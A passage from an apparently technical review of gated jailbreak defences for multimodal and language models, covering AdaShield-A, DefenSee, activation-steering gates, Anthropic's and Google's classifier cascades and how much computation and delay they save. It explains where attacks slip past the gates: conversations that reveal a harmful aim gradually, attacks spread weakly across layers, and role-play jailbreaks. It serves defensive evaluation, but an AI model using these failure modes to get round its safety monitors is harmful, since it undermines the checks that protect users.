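AdaShield-A made the answers much safer and hardly less helpful. But Defensive Prompt Patch, which appends a protective text to the prompt, did better on all four measures, so a well-chosen prompt seems to have done little harm to this model's ordinary answers. AdaShield-A did not help the model understand users better. In the dialogues that stated a harmful purpose first, the model picked the right description of the user's intention 51.30% of the time, down from 76.20%. Liu, Kim and colleagues interpret this as more conservative answering.

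These dialogues also show that a gate needs a rule for how long the defence stays on. If the gate scores each message separately and the harmful purpose comes first, it may switch the defence on for that message and off again for the innocent-sounding follow-ups that serve the same purpose. Keeping the defence on for the rest of the conversation would avoid this but would also prolong every false alarm. When the purpose emerges gradually, the gate may never switch the defence on, because no message in those dialogues is plainly unsafe by itself. To catch these attacks, the gate would have to score the conversation as a whole.

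### DefenSee: two reference sets

DefenSee stores harmless examples as well as attacks to try to handle harmless requests that look suspicious. The defence behind its gate also does far more work than AdaShield-A's.

When the gate switches DefenSee on, it first analyses the image in three ways at once. One component computes a heatmap of the regions an image model responds to most strongly and most weakly, because an attacker might put harmful content in either. Another separates the main subject from the background, and a third extracts any text. GPT-4o then describes the processed images in words, treating the strong and weak regions separately. DefenSee puts these descriptions, the extracted text and the user's request into a template that instructs the protected model to act as a security auditor. The model is to refuse if the combination could lead to a harmful answer, and otherwise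 to carry out the request safely.

Like ECSO's captioning, this turns harmful content in the image into text, but it takes several image models and calls to GPT-4o for each request that triggers the gate. Some of that work may be unnecessary. When Wang, Fok and Thing removed any one of the three analyses, attack success on one set of image-and-text attacks rose from 1.79% to at most 2.26%.

The gate embeds the image and text together with CLIP and computes two scores. For an input x, let m be its highest cosine similarity to any stored malicious example and b its highest similarity to any stored harmless one. Then

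s_mal = m and s_ben = 1 − b

Higher values of both scores indicate a more suspicious input. s_mal is high when the input resembles a known attack, and s_ben is high when it resembles no known harmless request. The thresholds are 0.72 for s_mal and 0.16 for s_ben. Since s_ben is 1 minus a similarity, its threshold corresponds to a similarity of 0.84. An input therefore needs a higher similarity to a stored harmless example to count as familiar (0.84) than an attack needs to a stored attack to be flagged (0.72).

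What the gate does when the scores disagree is unclear, because the paper contains two different rules. In the main text, DefenSee runs if either score exceeds its threshold. In the appendix, it stays off if either score falls below its threshold, so it runs only if both are high enough. Four inputs show the difference between this "either" rule and this "both" rule:

| Input | Malicious similarity | Harmless similarity | s_mal (threshold 0.72) | s_ben (threshold 0.16) | Either rule | Both rule |
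|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles attacks only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80, above | 0.40, above | Run | Run |
| Resembles neither set | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55, below | 0.50, above | Run | Skip |
| Resembles both sets | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75, above | 0.10, below | Run | Skip |
| Resembles harmless requests only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50, below | 0.10, below | Skip | Skip |

The rules agree on inputs that resemble only one of the two sets, and disagree on inputs that resemble neither or both. An input that resembles neither might be a new kind of attack or an ordinary request on a subject missing from the stored examples. An input that resembles both might be a chemistry student's question about a toxic gas, or an attack phrased like one.

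Switching from one rule to the other involves an exact trade. Let A be the event that s_mal exceeds its threshold and B the event that s_ben does. For any group of inputs,

P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B)

With the thresholds fixed, the right-hand side is the same under the two rules. As an invented example, suppose s_mal flags 80% of attacks, s_ben flags 90%, and 75% are flagged by both. Gate recall is then 95% under the either rule and 75% under the both rule. Suppose also that the scores flag 5% and 20% of harmless requests, with 3% flagged by both. The either rule then runs the defence on 22% of harmless requests and the both rule on 3%. At a base rate of 0.2%, the trigger rates are about 22.1% and 3.1%, so the either rule catches an additional 20% of all attacks but runs the defence about seven times as often.

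So an engineer who copied the thresholds without knowing which rule they belonged to could build a very different gate from the one tested.

### How DefenSee's thresholds were chosen, and its results

Wang, Fok and Thing chose the thresholds by a grid search, meaning that they tried many pairs of values and kept the best. The best pair was the one with the lowest value of

R = c_mal × ASR + c_ben × FRR

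where ASR is the attack success rate, FRR is the false rejection rate, and both weights were 1. Equal weights sound neutral, but they apply to rates and not to numbers of requests. In a service with 20 attacks among 10,000 requests, one percentage point of attack success is a fifth of an attack, while one point of false rejections is about 100 harmless requests. At that base rate, the formula treats one successful attack as being as bad as 499 refusals of harmless requests. Some operators might accept that exchange, but they should choose it deliberately.

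The formula has no term for computation, yet Wang, Fok and Thing also present the gate as a way to save it. If two pairs of thresholds led to the same attack success and the same refusals, the search would rate them equally, even if one triggered the defence on 5% of requests and the other on 50%.

The threshold search used selected attacks from MM-SafetyBench and harmless questions from MM-Vet, and the final evaluation uses the same two benchmarks. The thresholds are therefore fitted to them, and results on new traffic would probably be worse.

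In the table below, the undefended figures are averages over the three types of picture in MM-SafetyBench. Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which model has which false rejection rate, so the last two columns omit the model names.

| Defence | Attack success, MiniGPT4 | Attack success, LLaVA | False rejections, one model | False rejections, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.28% | 40.73% | not reported | not reported |
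| ECSO | 43.04% | 35.10% | 3.21% | 3.90% |
| AdaShield-S | 10.34% | 0.50% | 30.28% | 19.04% |
| AdaShield-A | 8.11% | 0.18% | 28.21% | 13.07% |
| DefenSee | 1.40% | 0.08% | 13.76% | 12.16% |

DefenSee stopped the most attacks and refused fewer harmless questions than either version of AdaShield. But it still refused about one in eight harmless questions, which would be hard to accept in an ordinary chatbot. It is unknown how much of the improvement over AdaShield-A comes from the second reference set, because the defence behind the gate also differs and there is no run of DefenSee without its gate.

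The paper also doesn't report the gate's recall or trigger rate, though its results put limits on both. If attacks that the gate misses succeed as often as attacks on the undefended model, missing 10% of attacks on MiniGPT4 would by itself produce an attack success rate of 4.7%. The measured rate was 1.40%, so the gate can have missed at most about 3% of attacks. The same calculation for LLaVA gives a maximum of 0.2%. Gate recall was apparently very high on this benchmark, unless the missed attacks were ones that the models refuse anyway.

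A harmless request can be refused only if the defence runs or the model itself refuses. If the undefended models refused no more than ECSO did, DefenSee must have run on at least 8% of the harmless questions for one model and 11% for the other. The published results are consistent with any share from these minimums up to 100%.

The timings leave the same uncertainty. On 50 harmless and 50 malicious queries, the average time per query was 5.15 seconds with no defence, 5.27 with AdaShield-A, 6.68 with DefenSee and more than 15 with ECSO. DefenSee thus added an average of 1.53 seconds, or about 30%. The defence may have run on all 100 queries, adding an average of 1.53 seconds to each, or only on the 50 attacks, adding an average of 3.06 seconds to each and almost nothing to the harmless queries. A service with few attacks would see the delay on nearly every request in the first case and on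 very few in the second. The overall average fits both cases, so how much time the gate saved is unknown.

### The default for unfamiliar inputs

Every similarity gate needs a rule for inputs that resemble nothing in storage. DefenSee's either rule runs the defence on them. Its both rule doesn't, and neither does AdaShield-A or any other gate that stores only attacks. A gate can also give unfamiliar inputs a check that takes less computation, as EDDF seems to do when it directly classifies requests that match no stored summary.

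A worked example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests. Of these, 8,000 clearly resemble stored harmless requests, 300 resemble stored attacks and 1,700 resemble neither. There are 20 attacks in all, 12 among the 300 and 8 among the 1,700. The full defence takes 3 seconds and stops 90% of attacks, while a cheaper check takes 0.1 seconds and stops half. (All these figures are invented, and they leave out attacks that the model would refuse by itself.)

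| Treatment of unfamiliar inputs | Runs of the full defence | Added computing time | Attacks stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 2,000 | 6,000 seconds | 18.0 of 20 |
| Cheaper check | 300 | 1,070 seconds | 14.8 of 20 |
| No defence | 300 | 900 seconds | 10.8 of 20 |

Here the lighter check recovers more than half of the protection lost when the gate leaves the defence off, and it adds very little time. The result depends on how well the check handles attacks unlike any seen before. A check that relies on the same embeddings as the gate would add little. A fixed protective prompt, such as the one in AdaShield-S, is a plausible candidate because it has the protected model judge the request and doesn't depend on stored examples. But it would be a poor choice for a model such as MiniGPT-v2, because it ruined that model's ordinary answers.

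The right default also depends on how often the defence refuses harmless requests. If it refuses many, running it on inputs unlike any stored example makes the service unreliable for anyone who asks something unusual.

An AdaShield-style gate cannot treat unfamiliar inputs separately, because it has only one score. A similarity of 0.5 to the nearest stored attack may belong to an ordinary holiday photograph or to a new kind of jailbreak. With two scores, an operator can assign a different action to each of the four combinations in DefenSee's table. For example, an input that resembles both sets might go to a judge model, because its similarity scores don't show whether it is an attack.

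### Switching a defence on inside the model

A gate can also act on the protected model's activations. In conditional activation steering, a method that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a stored "condition vector" represents the kind of prompt that should trigger a change. The method measures how similar the model's activations are to that vector. If the similarity s passes a threshold τ, it adds a "refusal vector", a list of numbers that pushes the model towards refusing. With h as the activations, v as the refusal vector and α as the strength of the push:

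h′ = h + αv if s > τ; otherwise h′ = h

This rule is the same as AdaShield-A's, except that it adds a vector instead of a prompt. Adding a vector takes almost no computation, so the gate's purpose is again to protect harmless answers. Without it, the method would push the model towards refusing everything.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, use a learned-score gate at every layer of the model. At each layer, they reduce the activations to a short list of features, z, and a simple classifier turns these into a probability that the prompt is a jailbreak:

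p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here w and b are numbers that the classifier learned from labelled prompts. If p exceeds 0.7, the model skips that layer's output. The idea is that a jailbreak can't work without those layers, so skipping them disrupts it.

The test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of the method. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 answers intact.

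"Stopped" is used broadly here to include answers that were garbled, cut short or repetitive. Such answers may be acceptable when the prompt is an attack, but the same fault spoiled six harmless answers, and users would probably find a garbled answer more confusing than a refusal. Kadali and Papalexakis report no run without the method, so some of the 78 jailbreaks might have failed anyway. The test prompts were mostly written by people, with role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, and included none of the odd strings that search programs produce.

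Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were role-plays that kept repeating their instructions. Others affected many layers weakly, so none reached 0.7. An attack with a probability of 0.65 at each of the model's 32 layers would trigger nothing, while a harmless prompt at 0.71 in a single layer would lose that layer. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest adding up the evidence across layers. That would catch more of the spread-out attacks, but it might also flag harmless prompts that look slightly suspicious in every layer.

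### Graded responses and responses on both sides

A hard threshold treats two nearly identical inputs in opposite ways. With τ = 0.7, an input at 0.69 gets no steering and one at 0.71 gets all of it. Graded steering makes the strength depend on the score instead. One simple version is

h′ = h + α × max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)) × v

At a score of 0.71 the push is about 3% of full strength, at 0.85 it is 50%, and at 1 it is 100%. A prompt that barely crosses the threshold now gets a weak push, which may leave the answer to a harmless request unchanged but may also fail to stop an attack. Grading therefore works best when attacks generally score well above harmless requests and few inputs score near the threshold. If the scores overlap heavily, as they did for most of the embedding models that API7 tested, many attacks get only a weak push.

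Some defences outside the model can also be run at different strengths. An operator could run JailGuard with two altered versions of a mildly suspicious prompt and eight of a very suspicious one, which would save computation and make the gate's errors less serious. A judge model is harder to adjust this way because a partial verdict is useless, but a smaller judge could handle the borderline cases.

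A defence can also act whichever way the decision goes. SafeCoDe, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, makes refusals more likely if a judge model classifies a request as unsafe and less likely if it classifies the request as safe. For roughly the first five tokens of the answer, it changes the answering model's scores for tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as those in "I'm sorry". Adding λ to a token's score multiplies the odds of that token by e^λ. If a model would begin with a refusal half the time, adding λ = 2 after an unsafe verdict raises that probability to about 88%, and subtracting it after a safe verdict lowers the probability to about 12%.

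When SafeCoDe's judge classifies a request as safe, the method makes a refusal less likely. This could help models that refuse too readily, which a gate can't do by leaving a defence off, but it also makes a missed attack more dangerous. If AdaShield-A misses an attack, the model's own safety training is still as likely as usual to produce a refusal, whereas SafeCoDe lowers that likelihood. SafeCoDe's judge receives the image, the question and a caption written by a stronger model, which together provide much more information than a similarity score. However, captioning and judging every request requires the kind of computation that a similarity gate is supposed to avoid.

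## How much computation a gate saves

The computation that a gate saves depends on three numbers: the cost of one gate check (g), the cost of one run of the defence (d) and the trigger rate (t). The mean cost per input is

C = g + t × d

Without a gate the mean cost is simply d, so the gate saves computation only if g + t × d is less than d. Rearranged, this gives the break-even condition

g < (1 − t) × d

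The right-hand side is the computation that the gate avoids by skipping defence runs, averaged over all inputs. Computation can be measured in dollars, processor time or arithmetic operations, as long as g and d use the same unit.

The trigger rate depends on three other numbers. With b as the base rate, r as gate recall and f as the share of harmless inputs that trigger the gate,

t = b × r + (1 − b) × f

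### An example service

In an invented example, a service receives one million queries, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its gate uses 2% as much computation per query as the defence, and triggers on 92% of attacks and 8% of harmless queries. The defence then runs on 920 attacks and 79,920 harmless queries, 80,840 in all. The one million gate checks use as much computation as another 20,000 runs of the defence, which brings the total to the equivalent of 100,840 runs. This is about 90% less than running the defence on every query, but the other 80 attacks reach the model with the defence off.

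The table below changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Runs of the defence | Cost of gate checks, in defence runs | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,840 | 20,000 | 100,840 | 89.9% |
| Gate recall of 100% | 80,920 | 20,000 | 100,920 | 89.9% |
| 4% of harmless queries trigger | 40,880 | 20,000 | 60,880 | 93.9% |
| Gate costs 1% of the defence | 80,840 | 10,000 | 90,840 | 90.9% |
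| Gate costs 50% of the defence | 80,840 | 500,000 | 580,840 | 41.9% |
| Half of all queries are attacks | 500,000 | 20,000 | 520,000 | 48.0% |

Running the defence on the 80 missed attacks would take almost no extra computation. Moving the threshold, the usual way to catch more attacks, adds more because it also runs the defence on more harmless queries. The row where the gate uses half as much computation as the defence roughly describes a method like EDDF, which needs a model call before it can compare anything. The last row shows why a test set full of attacks can greatly understate the saving on ordinary traffic.

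At a trigger rate of 8.084%, the gate saves computation as long as it uses less than about 92% as much as the defence per input. In the formula, d must be the defence's average computation over the inputs that trigger the gate. If those inputs are twice as long as the average and the defence's computation grows in proportion to length, the 80,840 runs use as much computation as 161,680 ordinary ones, and the saving falls to about 82%.

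### Anthropic's first cascade

The best measurements from a real service are for gates that use a learned score, and the same computation formula applies to them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are cascades, or chains of checks in which each stage passes only some inputs on to one that uses more computation. They are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

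A Constitutional Classifier is a language model fine-tuned on synthetic data to recognise harmful conversations. The data follow a "constitution", a written set of rules about what counts as harmful. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, so it can judge each part of the answer in light of the prompt. The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and took about 50% more computation to run than the previous pair. It had no gate, so it is the baseline for what follows.

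In the first cascade, a small exchange classifier screens all traffic, and a larger one, made from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only what the small one flags. The small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the large one. Because it can't refuse anything by itself, a false alarm only triggers an extra check. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test collections. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

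Taking the cost of the second stage as 1, the formula gives

C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A stricter threshold that escalated 5% of traffic instead of 10% would have lowered the mean computation only from 0.43 to 0.38, so the gate itself was the obvious place to look for savings.

### An almost free gate

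The second cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, uses a linear probe as its gate. The probe takes activations, which are numbers the protected model has already computed while processing the conversation, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. In their example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

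Training the probe takes some care, because the labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to produce a score after every token. A harmful exchange may open with a perfectly harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set it off. They also weighted the training error at each position t by

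wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where z is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Suppose an exchange has just three positions, with scores of −2, 0 and 3. The third carries about 95% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe learns mainly from the passage where the harm is plain and can leave the opening alone. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a mistake and nearly all of the penalty falls on it, which is right for a system in which a single flag can cut off an answer.

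In production, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each answer. If its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final decision uses both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Most gates discard their score after deciding whether to run the costly defence. In this case, combining the probe's score with the classifier's output helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone.

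Anthropic ran this system in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Because the gate uses almost no computation, the formula gives mean computation of 0.055 of a second-stage check, compared with 0.43 for the first cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, and Cunningham and colleagues report roughly eightfold. Most of the reduction comes from using a gate that needs less computation. A gate that used none but still escalated 10% of traffic would have cut computation 4.3-fold, and the fall from 10% to 5.5% contributes another factor of 1.8.

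A similarity gate usually can't use this little computation, because it needs its own embedding model. The Gemma figures use a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, an encoder with 80 million parameters needs 2% as much computation as a 4-billion-parameter classifier reading the same text, so the 2% in the example service is realistic. Comparing one embedding of 768 numbers with 10,000 stored ones adds only about 15 million operations, fewer than the encoder uses on a single token. A gate that compares activations could in principle do without the encoder, but kNNGuard, for example, puts its own instruction in front of the prompt, so it needs a separate pass through the model.

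### How much of the 40-fold saving is due to gating

Cunningham and colleagues report that the production system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Only part of this saving comes from gating.

The first cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. But switching to the updated second-stage classifier and its more efficient software reduced computation threefold without a gate, which leaves a factor of 1.8 (5.4/3) for staging. The formula gives 2.3 (1/0.43). Rounding in the published figures may explain the difference, but by either number the first gate only about halved the computation.

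The production system includes the same threefold gain. Its total reduction is nearly 43-fold before rounding, so gating accounts for about 14-fold (the formula's estimate is 18-fold). That total is measured against the exchange classifier, which used 50% more computation than the system it replaced. Compared with that earlier system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

None of these factors applies to the computation used by the whole service. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that their Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the protected model's computation. If the previous-generation system in the newer comparison had the same overhead, the production system's would be about 0.8%. With the model's own computation set at 100, the total would then fall from 123 to about 101, or 18%. That would save a company of Anthropic's size a large sum of money, but it is much less than a 40-fold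 reduction.

### Security and refusals in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic also paid outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The reward was up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer met at least half as many items on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer did.

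| System | Relative computation | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier, no gate | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

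The first cascade and the ungated classifier have almost identical rates, but this is weak evidence that the gate doesn't weaken security, because the rates rest on five discoveries and two. If discoveries came at random at a steady rate, the 95% intervals for the true rate would be about 0.001 to 0.03 per thousand queries for two discoveries in 226,000, and about 0.003 to 0.02 for five in 569,000. The table might look much the same even if the gate had doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Red-teamers also build on their own earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty is even larger.

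The tests differed in other ways too. Both cascades had a newer second-stage classifier than the ungated system. For both, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that work on every question. The production system also protected a different model. Better preparation should help red-teamers find more successful attacks, and a better classifier should stop more of them, so these results can't isolate the gate's effect.

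Red-teamers reported needing an average of 33 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability in the first cascade, less than for the ungated classifier. No attack from the reward programme got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the production system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got all eight questions answered.

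A cleaner test would run the same attacks through the second stage with and without the gate. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this. On their recorded exchanges, a probe cascade missed fewer attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier did when it ran on every exchange, and it used about a hundredth of the computation. By the formula, using that little computation means escalating only about 1% of exchanges. In production they chose to escalate more than five times that share. The people who wrote the recorded attacks were also not trying to beat this particular probe.

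The probe flagged 5.5% of production traffic and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the flagged requests. Refusing every request the probe flagged at that threshold would have blocked about 110 times as many. Avoiding those refusals is the main practical advantage of a gate over a lightweight filter used alone. The production system used less computation than the first cascade but had a slightly higher refusal rate.

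### Two thresholds: the Gemini cascade

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, also with a learned-score gate. Their probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- At or below τ₁, the cascade treats the request as harmless.
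- Between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model reads the request and decides.
- At or above τ₂, the cascade treats the request as an attack without asking the language model.

The trigger rate is now the share of inputs between the two thresholds. On a service with few attacks, the upper threshold saves hardly any computation. Suppose that in the example service half of the 920 detected attacks and 1% of the 79,920 harmless triggers scored above τ₂. The upper threshold would avoid 1,259 of the 80,840 defence runs, or less than 2%, but about 800 harmless requests would be treated as attacks without the defence checking them. An upper threshold makes sense only if the probe is more reliable than the language model at high scores.

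The probe may well be more accurate than the language model on some inputs. Sending 8% of queries to the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and beyond a certain point, sending more queries to Flash increased the error. The probe raised fewer false alarms than Flash on short harmless questions that resemble attacks (6.71% against 14.09%), but it missed more of the attacks spread over several messages (26.25% against 13.51%). So the language model is most useful where the probe is unsure.

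Kramár and colleagues measured error as a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a method can have a low error and still miss many attacks. Their error bars also overlapped for most settings.

They also report that a cascade with Flash beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If queries are of similar length, this can't be the 8% setting, because sending 8% of them to Flash would cost at least 8% as much as running Flash on all of them, or about a twelfth. A fiftieth would mean sending around 2% of queries, or sending ones much shorter than average. The second explanation is plausible, since some of the test prompts were close to a million tokens long. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. This research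 helped Google put probes for cyber misuse into production, but the cascade's savings were measured on test sets, not live traffic.

### A gate that recognises a subject

A gate can select content on subjects where attacks would be dangerous and leave the costly defence to recognise the attacks. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, the safety report published with the product in July 2025, describes a gate of this kind. A fast classifier checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether it falls into a prohibited category and whether the user may see it. The two tiers check the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output.

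OpenAI's classifier is another learned-score gate, but a similarity gate could plausibly do the same job. Embeddings are sensitive to topic, which helps when the gate only has to identify the subject.

On a sample that represents production traffic, the classifier had a recall of 96.0% for biology content and a precision of 73.7%, meaning that 73.7% of what it flagged really was about biology. Together these determine the trigger rate. If a share s of traffic concerns biology, the classifier flags

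t = 0.960 × s / 0.737 ≈ 1.3 × s

If 3% of a service's traffic were about biology (an invented figure), the reasoning model would run on about 3.9% of content. The gate saves more computation when the subject is rarer in the traffic.

The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8%, but this figure and the classifier's 96.0% come from different tests, so their product of about 80% is not a valid estimate of the share of attacks the system catches. The 96.0% is the share of ordinary biology content that the classifier recognised. The 83.8% comes from a deliberately hard set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. Neither figure measures gate recall, which is the share of attacks that the gate passes on to the reasoning model.

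OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers for cybersecurity but reports no recall for either. The gate may save less computation there. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests closely resemble common defensive ones and somewhat resemble everyday coding requests, which are a large part of what people ask these models. A topic classifier with a low threshold would send many of these defensive and coding requests to the second tier.

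### Stages that can only block

Some pipelines run checks that need little computation before those that need more, but don't let the early checks approve an input. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from interchangeable parts. These parts include pattern-matching rules, a linear classifier based on word frequencies, a database of known attacks that rejects any prompt whose embedding is close to a stored one, two small neural classifiers, and ShieldGemma, a language model used to judge prompts. Each stage either blocks a prompt or passes it to the next.

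In a sequence of filters, only blocked prompts skip the later stages, so the share of inputs that reaches the last stage is 1 minus the share blocked earlier. If the earlier stages in the example service blocked every attack and nothing else, the last stage would still run on 999,000 of a million queries, a saving of 0.1%. A gate saves computation on ordinary traffic because it can let harmless inputs skip the expensive check.

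Rao and colleagues nevertheless report that average time fell from about 450 seconds to 47, which they describe as more than ten times faster than ShieldGemma (the ratio is 9.5). They timed three combinations, on attack prompts only:

| Stages | Attacks blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Attack database and small classifiers | 50.6% | 30.1 seconds |
| Pattern rules, attack database, small classifiers and ShieldGemma | 65.7% | 450.3 seconds |
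| Linear classifier, attack database and small classifiers | 96.5% | 47.2 seconds |

The reported speed-up comes from comparing the last two rows, and the most obvious difference between them is that only one includes ShieldGemma. Leaving out a slow component saves time, but it isn't staging. The first and third rows show the effect of adding the linear classifier, which increased the time from 30 seconds to 47. The results therefore don't show that any of the speed-up comes from staging.

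The increase is hard to explain. If the linear classifier ran first and blocked nearly all of the 1,456 attacks within a fraction of a second, only about 51 prompts would have reached the slower stages. Those prompts would have had to take more than 20 minutes each to bring the average over all the prompts to 47 seconds. The timings probably include other work, or the later stages ran even on prompts that had already been blocked.

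The linear classifier caught 96.5% of attacks, but it also blocked about 13% of harmless prompts, which is too many for it to refuse requests by itself. Rao and colleagues treat harmless prompts as the positive class, so they report these results as a "specificity" of 96.5% and a "sensitivity" of 87.0%. They mistakenly present the specificity as evidence that the classifier rarely blocks harmless prompts. The classifier looks much more useful as a gate in front of a better judge. On the example service, it would trigger on about 13% of queries, and running the judge only on those would save up to 87% of the judge's computation.

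### Computation and waiting time

A gate can reduce both computation and waiting time, whereas running a defence alongside the protected model, as SelfDefend does, shortens only the wait.

Another example is *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which converts a request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone and checks whether anything important has disappeared. A separate check assesses the original request directly, and the system blocks the request if either check flags it. Both checks run while the protected model writes its answer. The system holds the answer back until the checks finish, so the user waits for the checks or the answer, whichever takes longer, plus a little time to release the text.

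DoubtProbe added 5% to the total time on average, while SmoothLLM, in the same comparison, made requests take about 14 times as long. The 5% measures added time, not added computation. For every request, DoubtProbe runs four components, each with its own prompt to a language model. In the main tests, that model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is as large as the model being protected.

Yin and colleagues timed only five harmless and five harmful prompts, three times each, and sent one request at a time. On a busy server, the defence and the answers share the same processors, so running them in parallel could slow responses for everyone. A gate would help because it reduces the total amount of work, which running in parallel does not.

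The two approaches also combine well. In the table below, the model takes 5 seconds to write an answer, a gate check takes 0.05 seconds and the gate triggers on 8.084% of queries, as in the example service. The defence takes either 3 seconds or 7. (The times are invented.)

| Arrangement | Average wait, 3-second defence | Average wait, 7-second defence | Runs of the defence per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
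| Defence first, then the answer | 8.00 seconds | 12.00 seconds | 1,000,000 |
| Gate first, then defence if triggered, then the answer | 5.29 seconds | 5.62 seconds | 80,840 |
| Defence alongside the answer | 5.00 seconds | 7.00 seconds | 1,000,000 |
| Gate, and defence if triggered, alongside the answer | 5.00 seconds | 5.17 seconds | 80,840 |

If the defence is faster than the model, running the two in parallel removes the wait, so a gate would only save computation. If the defence is slower, a gate shortens the wait for the 92% of queries that don't trigger it. The delay is uneven, which the averages don't show. When the gate runs first and the defence takes 7 seconds, one query in twelve still takes about 12 seconds, and most of those queries are harmless.

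Users also notice the wait for the first word, which total time doesn't measure. Chatbots normally show an answer as the model writes it, so people start reading almost at once. If a system holds the answer back until a 3-second check finishes, the first word arrives about 3 seconds late, even if the last word arrives on time. Anthropic's exchange classifiers avoid most of this delay by checking the answer in batches as it appears. They can stop a harmful answer partway through, but the user may already have seen its beginning.

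A defence can run in parallel with the model only if it judges the request or the answer. A defence that changes what the model reads has to finish before the model starts. For example, AdaShield-A has to choose its protective prompt first, and DefenSee has to describe the image. The user waits for every run of such a defence, so only a faster defence or a gate that skips some runs can shorten the average wait.

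## How attacks get past the gate

How much protection a service loses by using a gate depends on how many attacks the gate skips, and also on which ones.

### Gate recall as a ceiling

Gate and defence together stop an attack only if the gate triggers and the defence then recognises the attack. With r as gate recall and s as the defence's recall on the attacks it receives,

end-to-end recall = r × s

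End-to-end recall is at most r, because s is at most 1. A perfect defence behind a gate with 92% recall stops only 92% of attacks.

The example service had 1,000 attacks among its million queries. A defence that catches 95% of attacks would miss 50 of them if it ran on every query. With the gate, it runs on 920 of the attacks and misses 46. The other 80 never reach it, so 126 attacks get through in total, about two and a half times as many as without the gate. Halving the number of attacks the gate misses would stop 38 more, compared with 23 more from halving the defence's miss rate.

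Each additional gate lowers the maximum share of attacks the defence can stop. If an attack has to trigger two gates in a row and each catches 95% of the attacks it receives, only about 90% of attacks reach the defence.

### When the gate and the defence miss the same attacks

The figure of 126 assumes that the defence does as well on the 920 attacks it receives as it would on all 1,000. But an attack that fools the gate may be unusually likely to fool the defence too, or unusually unlikely. The true loss is the number of attacks that the gate skips and the defence would have caught. With the same two recalls, that number can vary a lot:

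| How the misses overlap | Skipped attacks that the defence would have caught | Attacks missed in total |
|---|---|---|
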